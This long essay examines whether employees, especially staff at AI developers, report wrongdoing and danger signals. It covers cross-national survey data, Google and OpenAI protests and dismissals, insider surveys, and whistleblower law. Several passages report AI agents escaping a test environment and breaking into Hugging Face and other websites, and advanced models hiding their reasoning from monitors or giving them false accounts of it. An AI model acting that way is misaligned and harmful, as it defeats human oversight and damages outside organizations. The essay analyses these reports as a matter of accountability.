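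Reporting rates can differ between countries just because employees define wrongdoing differently. Suppose that in each of two countries employees witness 20 serious incidents and 40 minor ones, and report 70 percent of the serious incidents and 40 percent of the minor ones. If employees in the first country count all 60 incidents as misconduct, their reporting rate is 50 percent (30 of 60). If employees in the second country count only the serious incidents, their rate is 70 percent (14 of 20), even though both groups behaved identically.

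Translation is a problem even in a careful study. Knoll and colleagues had their questionnaires translated and then translated back into English to catch mistakes. But the Chinese version still changed fear of "negative consequences" to fear of negative feedback, which is much milder. In another question, the Arabic version replaced fear of the disadvantages of speaking up with not wanting one's faults to show. China and Iraq, where participants answered these versions, had the two lowest scores for fear. Translation can't fully explain China's low scores, since the country also scored lowest on resignation, where the Chinese wording is closer to the English.

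Statistical checks also showed that people with the same underlying motive could give different scores in different countries. The researchers adjusted for this when they ranked countries, but the averages in the table above are unadjusted. Within Canada, English speakers scored 0.47 points higher on fear than French speakers, which is more than the typical distance between a country and the overall average (about 0.35). The gap could come from translation, local conditions or real cultural differences.

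In countries where the secret police once relied on informers, people may still associate reporting a colleague with betrayal. Knoll and colleagues suggest that growing up under authoritarian rule, for example in communist Eastern Europe, could affect employee silence, but they did not test this or ask about informers. Their samples from former communist countries show no consistent pattern. Croatia and Slovenia scored well above average on fear, Poland and Russia were close to average, and Romania was among the lowest. The Russian participants were about 30 on average, so few would remember much of Soviet rule. Comparing older and younger employees in the same country would be a better test, though age also affects job security.

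### Multinational companies and AI developers

National averages can be useful to a multinational company, but they don't predict how a particular employee will behave. Japanese employees rarely report the wrongdoing they see, so a low number of reports from a Tokyo office should not reassure managers. An anonymous channel may be especially useful in South Korea, although the evidence for that comes from students. These studies give little support for assuming that a Chinese colleague will be too deferential to object or that a Canadian will speak freely.

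Park and colleagues proposed comparing how often employees report wrongdoing, and by what route, at one multinational's sites in different countries. That would hold the company's rules constant, but not the law or the job market. Following employees who transfer between sites would help separate the effects of law and the job market from those of upbringing. If an engineer from Seoul who moves to London soon starts reporting wrongdoing the way her British colleagues do, her surroundings probably matter more than the culture she grew up in.

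The evidence on AI developers is thin and indirect because none of these studies sampled AI companies or asked about danger signals. Knoll and colleagues had no American sample, and their Chinese sample was 264 employees from various industries in Shenzhen. The IBE surveyed Hong Kong but not mainland China, according to CIR Magazine's *Bullying and sexual harassment going unreported in the workplace*.

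The ECI figures for the United States and China are nearly identical, so they give no reason to expect Chinese employees to report less inside their companies. But the figures cover everyday misconduct, and employees in either country may not have answered an online survey candidly. The figures also don't separate internal reports from external disclosures. The two countries could differ far more in external disclosure, because Chinese employees who distrust their company have no independent press at home to turn to.

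Europe is also hard to treat as a single case. In the IBE survey, 63 percent of British witnesses spoke up, compared with 53 percent of German ones. A London office of an American AI company may also follow its headquarters' rules. To compare developers directly, researchers would have to give staff in all three places the same detailed cases, such as a failed safety test that a manager wants to leave out of a report, and ask whom they would tell. They would also have to ask what each person's contract forbids and how easily that person could find another job. Without those answers, they would again be unable to separate the effects of culture from those of circumstances.

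## Petitions, resignations and dismissals at technology and AI companies

Most research on reporting is about people who act alone, but technology workers have often objected to their employers in groups, through petitions and walkouts. Staff at AI companies have recently done the same, and some have resigned or lost their jobs. News coverage of these cases shows how companies sometimes respond, but it can't be used to calculate rates because nobody counts the petitions that employees drafted and dropped, or the critics who left without speaking up.

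### Google in 2018

In early 2018, Google employees learned that the company was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. More than 3,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. Google first defended the work as non-offensive, but in June it told staff it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

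The signers made up less than 4 percent of a workforce of about 85,000, so a small minority seems to have been enough to win. They may have had influence out of proportion to their number if Google would have struggled to replace them. In February 2025, however, Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles.

In November 2018, about 20,000 people walked out of Google offices around the world, by the organizers' estimate. The *New York Times* had reported that Google gave a $90 million exit package to an executive accused of sexual misconduct, which he denied. The organizers demanded an end to forced arbitration (a contract term that keeps disputes out of court), equal pay, a public report on harassment, a better way to report misconduct and an employee representative on the board. Google did not put an employee on the board, but within about a week it stopped requiring arbitration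 for individual claims of sexual harassment or assault, and in 2019 it extended this to other disputes with employees.

The following April, two of the organizers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliation. Stapleton said the company had told her it would demote her, and Whittaker said it had told her to give up her work on AI ethics. Google denied retaliating, and both women had left the company by the end of July. They were two of the seven organizers who had signed the public statement of demands, while 20,000 people had taken part in the protest. Other participants may have suffered retaliation without saying so publicly, but joining a large protest was probably much safer than organizing it.

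### Dismissals after later protests

In April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California to protest Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Google dismissed 28 people and later dismissed others, bringing the total to about 50, according to the campaign group behind the protests. The company said everyone it dismissed had taken part in the disruption, but the group said some had only been nearby.

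Microsoft faced similar protests. In April 2025, it ended the employment of two engineers who had interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event, and in August it dismissed four more employees after protests that included a sit-in at its president's office. Both companies could cite behaviour that broke ordinary workplace rules, so these cases are weak evidence of how either would treat an employee who sent a worrying test result to a regulator.

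Microsoft did change course on one of the protesters' complaints in September 2025, when it cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some of its services. The *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets had reported the month before, partly from leaked Microsoft documents, that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The protests may have made the story more embarrassing or encouraged someone to leak. But the protesters had been making their demands for more than a year, and Microsoft acted within weeks of learning what the documents contained.

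Collective Action in Tech, a project by workers and researchers, keeps a public archive of petitions, strikes and protests in the industry. Readers can use it to see which tactics workers choose and when, but not to estimate how often such actions succeed, because it may omit complaints that managers settled quietly and won't include workers who had the same complaint but did nothing.

### Safety in numbers

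Suppose managers will dismiss at most five people over a critical letter, chosen at random from those who signed. If five people sign, all of them lose their jobs. If 1,000 sign, each has a 0.5 percent chance of dismissal. More signatures therefore lower q, the perceived chance of retaliation in the cost-benefit inequality. They may also raise p, the chance of success, because a company can't easily ignore 1,000 of its staff.

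The first few people to sign don't have this protection. Organizers can solve the problem by collecting names privately and publishing the letter only if, say, 500 people sign. But they still have to approach colleagues, any of whom might tell a manager, and managers who want to make an example of somebody are more likely to pick an organizer.

A petition also weakens diffusion of responsibility, because someone whose colleague asks for a signature has to answer.

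Signing a letter in large numbers protects employees much better when they express an opinion than when they disclose facts. Suppose five engineers have seen an AI model fail a safety test. A thousand colleagues can sign a letter saying the company is moving too fast. If the letter describes the failed test, managers will know the information came from one of the five, and all the signers may be breaking a confidentiality agreement. Organizers who want many signatures therefore have good reason to leave out the details a regulator would need to investigate.

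The signatures are also hard to interpret as evidence. The letter would look the same whether ten of the 1,000 signers had seen something alarming at work and the rest had relied on news reports, or nobody had seen anything. Signatures from people who have read the same incident report are not independent pieces of evidence. They are still informative, because the signers know the technology well and want their employers to slow down even though their wealth depends on it.

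### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It appeared a few weeks after news broke that OpenAI had tied departing employees' vested equity to a promise not to criticize the company (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. A group that small offered its signers hardly any protection.

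The signers complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but the risks that worried the signers were not yet illegal. They asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with the right expertise.

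The letter named general dangers, such as manipulation and loss of control over AI systems, but no specific incident. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* refers to this omission in its title. It also describes a pattern across technology companies in which executives lose enthusiasm for a safety or ethics team and gradually stop funding it. Some team members speak out, and the company then dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

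Despite the gap, the signers may still have had something specific to tell. They were asking for permission to disclose, and anyone who believed the agreements were enforceable would naturally ask first. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI had set up a new safety committee a week earlier, with many of its board members on it. The committee would have done little to reassure an employee who doubted the board.

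### Leaving quietly and leaving loudly

Several people had resigned from OpenAI by then. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on the long-term dangers of advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and publicly criticized the company for underinvesting in that work, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was redistributing the work.

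By August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI remained, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also resigned, told the magazine that the departures were uncoordinated and that people were "individually giving up". This resembles the resigned silence that researchers have described in other workplaces, except that these employees had good jobs to go to. Their departures also left fewer people at the company who were likely to recognize a danger.

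Later departures were more public. In February 2026, researchers responsible for safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic left within about a week of each other, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that several colleagues still at the company endorsed his criticism.

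One person's exit seems to have made it easier for others to speak here, although Hirschman's theory treats exit and voice as alternatives. Coxon no longer had a job at Anthropic to lose, and the colleagues could endorse an existing criticism without writing their own. In the Palermo experiment, students similarly refused an unethical request far more often after two others had openly objected. Unlike those students, Coxon's colleagues may have agreed with one another long before anyone spoke.

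In October, David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and wrote in *The Atlantic* that its culture was "broken". According to 650 KENI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), Robinson argued that safety controls fail repeatedly across the industry and that AI companies should be as strict as nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. It had recently delayed one model over safety concerns and paused training on its most advanced models until it had more safeguards.

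These resignations show that some well-informed people were worried enough to leave, but not what share of safety researchers feel this way. Researchers who leave for a better offer don't normally write essays about it, and those who stay because the safety work is going well have no reason to announce it.

### A thousand signatures and two dozen sources

In July 2026, over a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for "pacing", or slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. They wrote it after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

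The 2026 letter's thousand signers were about 80 times the number who signed in 2024. Staff opinion may have shifted, but the letters also asked for different things. The 2024 signers accused companies, including their own, of silencing them. By September 2026, some AI executives were also calling for a slower pace, which suggests the 2026 letter was less risky to sign.

Curi writes that top researchers can be outspoken because they are so scarce. A few have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, sometimes with favourable vesting terms, and companies let them argue freely on social media. Researchers and other employees say they helped push OpenAI to work with lawmakers on regulation instead of resisting it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also scrapped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. OpenAI says its policy positions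 ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology.

This fits Hirschman's argument that managers listen to valued people who could leave. But this bargaining power belongs mostly to an elite. A junior engineer, a contractor who labels data or a security guard may see something just as worrying but be much easier to replace.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said in November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

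The sources also said they were worried because the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They said the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a false account of it. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

Speaking to a journalist as one of more than two dozen unnamed sources offers some of the same protection as joining a petition, and it allows people to reveal more. But the article doesn't identify any model or test, so an outsider can't check whether the sources described many failures or the same few. The sources also chose to talk, and some worked outside the two companies, which employ thousands of people. Their accounts can show that a serious internal debate exists, but not how many employees take each side.

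OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back. In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputes that the models are hard to control.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. A week later, the researchers published a letter to the company's safety leadership. They wrote that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly, and urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models do.

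NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes posts in which each of the researchers describes what the company told them.

| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Mikita Balesni | Helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion; worked with other companies on keeping AI reasoning open to monitoring | Spoke too much to outside safety organizations |
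| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for the outside investigation of the intrusion | The way he communicated with METR, one of the investigators |
| Jasmine Wang | Coined the term "pacing" | Accessed an executive's email |

Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Wang says she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access. She also says she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes, Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

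OpenAI says it dismissed the three after an investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave NPR, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

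Both sides could be partly right. A researcher who shares documents with an evaluator every week may eventually share one that policy forbids, and a company may enforce that policy more strictly against a critic than against other employees. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI has treated employees who made similar mistakes but had never criticized the company, and only OpenAI has those records.

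Koch and two co-authors find the timing of the dismissals suspicious. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed "employee-like access" for outside evaluators on 12 September. On 29 September the company joined a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. It dismissed the researchers two days later. But the timing is weak evidence of a motive, because a company that wanted to punish them quietly would have had reason to avoid that week. Koch runs an organization that supports AI whistleblowers and campaigns for more oversight, and the article is an opinion piece.

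The dismissals could discourage other employees whatever the real reason was. An employee deciding whether to call an evaluator can see that two people who worked on an outside investigation lost their jobs, but cannot see the alleged violations. Wang said the lesson for those still at OpenAI was "you could be next, without being told why". OpenAI could reduce that fear by explaining which kinds of sharing it forbids, even if privacy prevents it from discussing the three cases.

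Similar disputes had arisen before. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had sent the board a memo on security after a major incident. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, quotes Aschenbrenner's claim that the company told him it had fired him, rather than warning him, because of the memo. OpenAI denied that raising concerns had led to his departure. In January 2026, it dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies.

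OpenAI may punish critics, but these cases do not establish that it does, even taken together, because a company with many critics will dismiss some of them for other reasons. If a company has 5,000 employees, a third of them have voiced safety concerns, and it dismisses 2 percent of its staff each year regardless of their views, about 33 critics will lose their jobs every year without any retaliation. To establish retaliation, researchers would have to show that critics lose their jobs more often than similar colleagues.

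At the end of October, twenty Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep the pause on its models in place until independent oversight exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

### Who first made the 2026 incidents public

Chan writes that OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. Koch writes that OpenAI disclosed this only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. The accounts are compatible if Hugging Face first announced a break-in and OpenAI then said that its agents were responsible.

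Much of the detail came from METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organizations that OpenAI let examine its internal records. Their report, released in late August, gave a fuller picture of the scale of the attack and how far the agents had misbehaved, according to NPR, although the two organizations called the investigation "brief".

OpenAI's agents also attacked or probed other organizations.

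| Incident | Who made it public first | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | The victim, according to Koch | Confirmed that its agents were responsible |
| A German-language wiki, reported in early September | Outside investigators, according to Koch | Kept it quiet for weeks |
| An Australian Medicare website, reported in late September | Unclear: the press or OpenAI | Reviewed its agents' activity and notified affected organizations |
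| US government websites, reported in late September | Unclear: the press or OpenAI | Reviewed its agents' activity and notified affected organizations |

Altman said of the delays that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked". OpenAI's own notifications may have led to some of the press reports, in which case the original source was the company or an organization it had notified.

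No insider is known to have been the first to expose any of these four cases, but this is weak evidence that AI insiders keep quiet. Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds in Dyck and colleagues' records. If AI insiders exposed incidents like these at the same rate, there would still be a 47 percent chance (0.83⁴) that they exposed none of the four. An employee may also have secretly tipped off a reporter or an investigator.

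The classification also does not show what employees did through official channels. Korbak handled technical questions for the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, so at least one insider helped make facts about the intrusion public without being the first to disclose it. Brown and colleagues would call this a role report and would not count Korbak as a whistleblower.

All four incidents affected somebody outside the company, who could notice the intrusion and announce it. A model that deceives its monitors during an internal test affects nobody outside, so the public depends on the company or its staff to disclose it. The claims in Mills's article about models that hide their reasoning came from people familiar with the companies' internal debates. The four intrusions are therefore weak evidence about who would first disclose a danger that was still confined to a company.

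An intermediary can also make a danger public without identifying the source. In an interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, Koch said that one leading AI company had no working monitoring for about three to four weeks after a major release. He did not name the company, which protects his source but prevents others from checking the claim.

### Surveys of AI insiders

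Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), and in the same interview he described its first survey of people who work at leading AI companies.

- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something they saw was a serious risk.
- None were confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it.
- More than 90 percent could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers.
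- Fifty-five percent worked at companies that claim to have an internal whistleblowing policy but did not know that it existed or where to find it.

Most respondents had no training in how to raise a concern, and some did not know whether they could go to the board. One worried about turning minor issues into major crises. US federal employees commonly had similar doubts about proof and seriousness, which a law against retaliation would not remove.

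The number of people who answered does not seem to be public, which makes the percentages hard to use. If only 20 people had answered, a result of 55 percent would be compatible with a true share from about 32 to 77 percent, even if AIWI had chosen them at random. AIWI instead sent links through its own network and later added an open call.

This recruitment probably attracted people unusually interested in whistleblowing, who should know more about support organizations than their colleagues do. The true share who cannot name one could therefore be higher than 90 percent. These respondents may also be more suspicious of their employers than most people are, so the survey could overstate distrust.

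AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes one respondent who expected using official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. It also reports a former insider's claim that managers would automatically learn if someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. If so, employees might avoid the training for fear of looking like future whistleblowers, and the company couldn't infer from low attendance how many had concerns.

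OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and in late 2025 Anthropic was preparing to publish its own, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. One obstacle to reporting at OpenAI is that its channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company if a report led to a dispute. Koch said that one AI company, which he did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

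AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* argues that internal channels matter because researchers routinely discuss problems with colleagues and will usually raise concerns internally first. It notes that about three-quarters of SEC whistleblower award recipients had done this. That figure covers only people who eventually reported outside their organization, so it leaves out the many whose concerns stayed inside.

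*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey of AI workers by the marketing firm Movchan Agency. In the survey, 82 percent said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent fear of losing equity.

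The question covers concerns ranging from a dangerous model to an inflated accuracy figure on a slide, and it counts anyone who has stayed silent even once in their career. Milliken and colleagues found almost the same share, 34 of 40, among employees in consulting, finance and other ordinary businesses. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than staff at the leading developers. The answers about equity are more interesting because they suggest that unvested shares may deter people from criticizing their employer even where no contract forbids it.

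AIWI has since opened a second survey, developed with Coventry University, for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, how they judge those concerns, what stops them from speaking and which channels they would use. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI includes questions about industry details that only insiders should be able to answer, and it checks for contradictory responses. AIWI has promised a report but did not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

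## Whether fraud-reporting rates transfer to danger signals at AI developers

Employees exposed more of the large US frauds in Dyck and colleagues' records than auditors did. That does not establish that staff at AI developers would expose serious dangers, so their silence would not show that the public is safe.

This inference uses the 17 percent of exposed frauds that employees revealed. To judge whether a hidden danger would come out, readers need the share of all frauds that employees expose, which is probably about 6 percent.

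The 17 percent could also be much higher at an AI developer even if employees there were no more willing to speak. Auditors and short sellers can study a company's accounts, but few outsiders can examine an unreleased model. A danger signal is an observation inside a developer which suggests that a system or practice could cause severe harm. If only employees can see these signals, employees will account for 100 percent of the signals exposed, even if 99 in 100 stay secret.

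### Choosing a comparison group

Nobody has a list of all the danger signals that AI staff have seen, so researchers can't directly measure how often staff report them. They can instead start from a base rate, which is the rate in a comparable group of past cases, and adjust it for known differences.

A good comparison group should resemble AI danger signals in what affects whether a witness discloses, such as the strength of the evidence, whether the conduct is illegal, and what the witness risks by disclosing. Its records should also include cases that stayed secret. None of the obvious candidates meets both criteria well.

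| | Fraud | Safety concerns | State secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical evidence | Documents about something that has happened | Signs of harm that may never happen | Documents about a deliberate programme |
| Illegal conduct? | Yes | Often not | Sometimes |
| Reward for disclosing | Occasionally very large | Rare | None, and a risk of prison |
| Most useful figure | Employees expose roughly 6% of all cases | Airline crew kept quiet on half of the occasions when they could have spoken up | Three exposed secrets lasted between 6 and 25 years |
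| Main weakness | Mostly large US companies around the year 2000 | Mostly about speaking up inside | Nobody can count the secrets that people still keep |

The best comparison depends on the danger. If a developer tells a regulator that a model passed a test it failed, fraud is a close comparison, because somebody has lied and a document can prove it. If researchers honestly disagree about whether a model's odd behaviour in a test means it would deceive its users, they are more like the engineers on the night before the *Challenger* launch. And if a company keeps its most capable model for internal use and lets only a small team know what it can do, state secrets may be a closer comparison.

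Fraud-reporting rates therefore transfer best to dangers that someone deliberately conceals and worst to dangers that nobody has recognized yet, as with the General Motors ignition switch.

Past cases at AI developers would be the most similar comparison group, but there are few of them, and they are known only because someone made them public. A forecaster would do better to try several groups and distrust any conclusion that depends on just one.

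### Reasons to expect fewer disclosures

An AI developer may create a danger without breaking any law. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model in a cybersecurity evaluation could break out and reach Hugging Face's systems, and who warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether current law would protect that employee. An accountant who reports fraud can name an offence that a prosecutor can act on, but an official told about a legal but dangerous model may have no power to act. Doubts about legal protection and about whether officials can act should both reduce disclosure, but the size of the effect is conjecture because no study described here isolates the effect of legality.

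The evidence is often ambiguous too. When a model appears to hide its reasoning in one test, the model may be dangerous or the test may be badly designed. US federal employees were more likely to stay silent when they doubted their proof or the seriousness of the wrongdoing, and about half of the AI insiders in AIWI's first survey had little confidence in their own ability to judge a risk. So there is decent evidence that such doubts make reporting less likely, although the effect was small in the federal data.

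AI staff can also have far more to lose than the typical witness to fraud. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity, and Beri and Baker cite a claim by OpenAI's chief executive that Meta had offered several of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. They add that the industry is tight-knit, so a whistleblower may lose friends as well as a career. At least 14 of their 30 famous whistleblowers had to overcome such social pressure. It is reasonable to expect large equity stakes to deter people from reporting, but the best study of stock options and whistleblowing provided only circumstantial evidence, and nobody has measured the effect at an AI developer.

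Rewards are rare because the main US programmes pay a share of the money the government collects, and it collects nothing for a danger that breaks no law. The evidence that rewards matter is fairly good, since qui tam suits became somewhat more common where court rulings made them more lucrative. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of any sanction, possibly above the 10 to 30 percent that the SEC pays, because they give up so much.

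Finally, whistleblowers may report too late. Most of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers first reported within a year, often only to someone inside the organization. A year is quick for an accounting fraud that lasts three, but a fast-moving AI developer could be using a new model within three months. If half of whistleblowers take more than a year to disclose, and those who haven't yet disclosed are equally likely to do so each month, only 16 percent would disclose in those three months. Whether AI staff would take this long is conjecture, and they might act faster because they think time is short.

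### Reasons to expect more disclosures

AI developers employ people whose job is to look for danger, and some of them joined because they were worried about it. Moral motives seem to matter a great deal in whistleblowing. Beri and Baker found them in at least 26 of their 30 cases. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who had all filed suits that could earn them money, but whose top motives were integrity, justice and altruism. Concern for others also had the largest effect in the federal data.

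AI safety staff plausibly have more of this concern than other employees, but this is conjecture. The concern may not lead to disclosure either. Someone who joined a company to make AI safer may keep quiet to preserve their influence, as some US officials did during the Vietnam War, or because they believe a scandal would benefit a less careful rival.

Strong job prospects should make employees less afraid of being fired. In the United States, higher unemployment benefits, which also make losing a job less harmful, led to more safety complaints. But good prospects make it easier to leave quietly, and a researcher who wants to keep working on the most advanced models has only a handful of possible employers. Beri and Baker found that whistleblowing harmed at least 13 careers and helped at least five. On balance, good prospects could therefore either increase or reduce disclosure by AI staff.

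Public attention may convince employees that a disclosure would achieve something. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic went viral. Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Employees may credit the resignation for both decisions, although new incidents involving AI agents came to light in the same weeks and could explain them. The roundup also covers a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Employees who believe that report have less reason to try internal channels and more reason to call a journalist, though nobody has tested this effect or the effect of public attention.

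Open letters, such as the one more than a thousand staff signed in July 2026, are the most visible difference between AI developers and other companies. But these letters rarely disclose specific facts, and it is conjecture that employees who sign them would also disclose evidence.

AI staff are probably more likely than accountants to say publicly that their employer is taking too many risks, but less likely to hand over proof of a specific risk.

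### Which concerns the law protects

Legal protection makes disclosure less risky only when it covers both the person and the concern. The table shows the protections in place in early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Concerns it protects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Dangers from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage); breaches of the law itself | In force since January 2026 |
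| EU AI Act | Breaches of the act | Protection due to apply from August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security; violations of law | In the Senate since May 2025 |
| Amendment to the US defence bill | Nearly the same, and it includes contractors | Introduced in June 2026; not known to have passed |

California's governor asked a group of experts for advice on regulating AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make developers more transparent. The legislature then passed SB 53, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The law's AI-specific protection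 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover a salesperson who overhears that a model failed a safety test.

SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk also excludes serious dangers, such as a model that an engineer thinks could shut down one hospital and kill 20 patients. To be protected when reporting that danger, the engineer would have to show that the company had broken some law, because most state laws protect only reports of violations. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception.

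European law protects people who report breaches of the law, including contractors. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents, so an employee who can't prove that a model is dangerous may still be able to prove that the company broke the law by skipping an assessment. The protection works through the laws of EU member states, so it probably does little for a researcher employed in San Francisco.

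The two US proposals would protect warnings about dangers that are not yet illegal. The same standard, "substantial and specific" danger, has applied to federal employees for decades, and according to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not required them to foresee a catastrophe. The engineer with the hospital example would have a good chance of qualifying. Both proposals would also protect people who turn out to be wrong, if their belief was reasonable.

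Congress could instead leave AI staff with less protection than they have now. A House draft called the Great American AI Act contains its own whistleblower clauses but would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If either draft overrode SB 53's protection without an equally strong replacement, employees in California would be less protected.

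That now looks less likely. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three newer proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws:

- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.
- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
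- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its first version was a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Whistleblower protection does not seem to be the priority in this round of AI legislation. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties but do not mention whistleblowers. Even campaigners for strict rules rank whistleblower protection below other measures. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies listed binding standards and independent audits as the minimum, and whistleblower protection among other measures that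 deserve attention.

New rules may also be slow to take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem.

### From one employee to fifty

If N people know about a danger and each independently discloses it with probability p, the chance of at least one disclosure is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For 50 people with a 2 percent chance each, this gives the 64 percent calculated earlier for a large fraud. Nobody has measured p for AI staff, so the 2 percent is an assumption, and other plausible assumptions give much lower results.

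| Who knows, and how likely each is to disclose | Chance of at least one disclosure |
|---|---|
| 50 people, 2% each | 64% |
| 50 people; 4% each in half of companies, 0% in the other half | 43.5% |
| 50 people; diffusion of responsibility cuts each person's chance to 1% | 39% |
| 50 people; 2% each in half of companies, 0% in the other half | 32% |
| 10 people, 2% each | 18% |

The average employee is equally willing to disclose in the first two rows. The results differ because doubling p in the more open companies raises the chance of disclosure only from 64 to 87 percent, while the chance in the other companies falls from 64 percent to zero.

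Differences between people in the same company do not lower the chance of disclosure in this way. If 25 of the 50 have a 4 percent chance and the other 25 have none, the chance of at least one disclosure is still 64 percent. A few timid colleagues therefore matter much less than something that silences everybody at once, such as a harsh contract or a manager the whole team fears.

As the last row shows, a developer that lets only ten people see a worrying test result cuts the chance of disclosure by more than two-thirds without threatening anyone.

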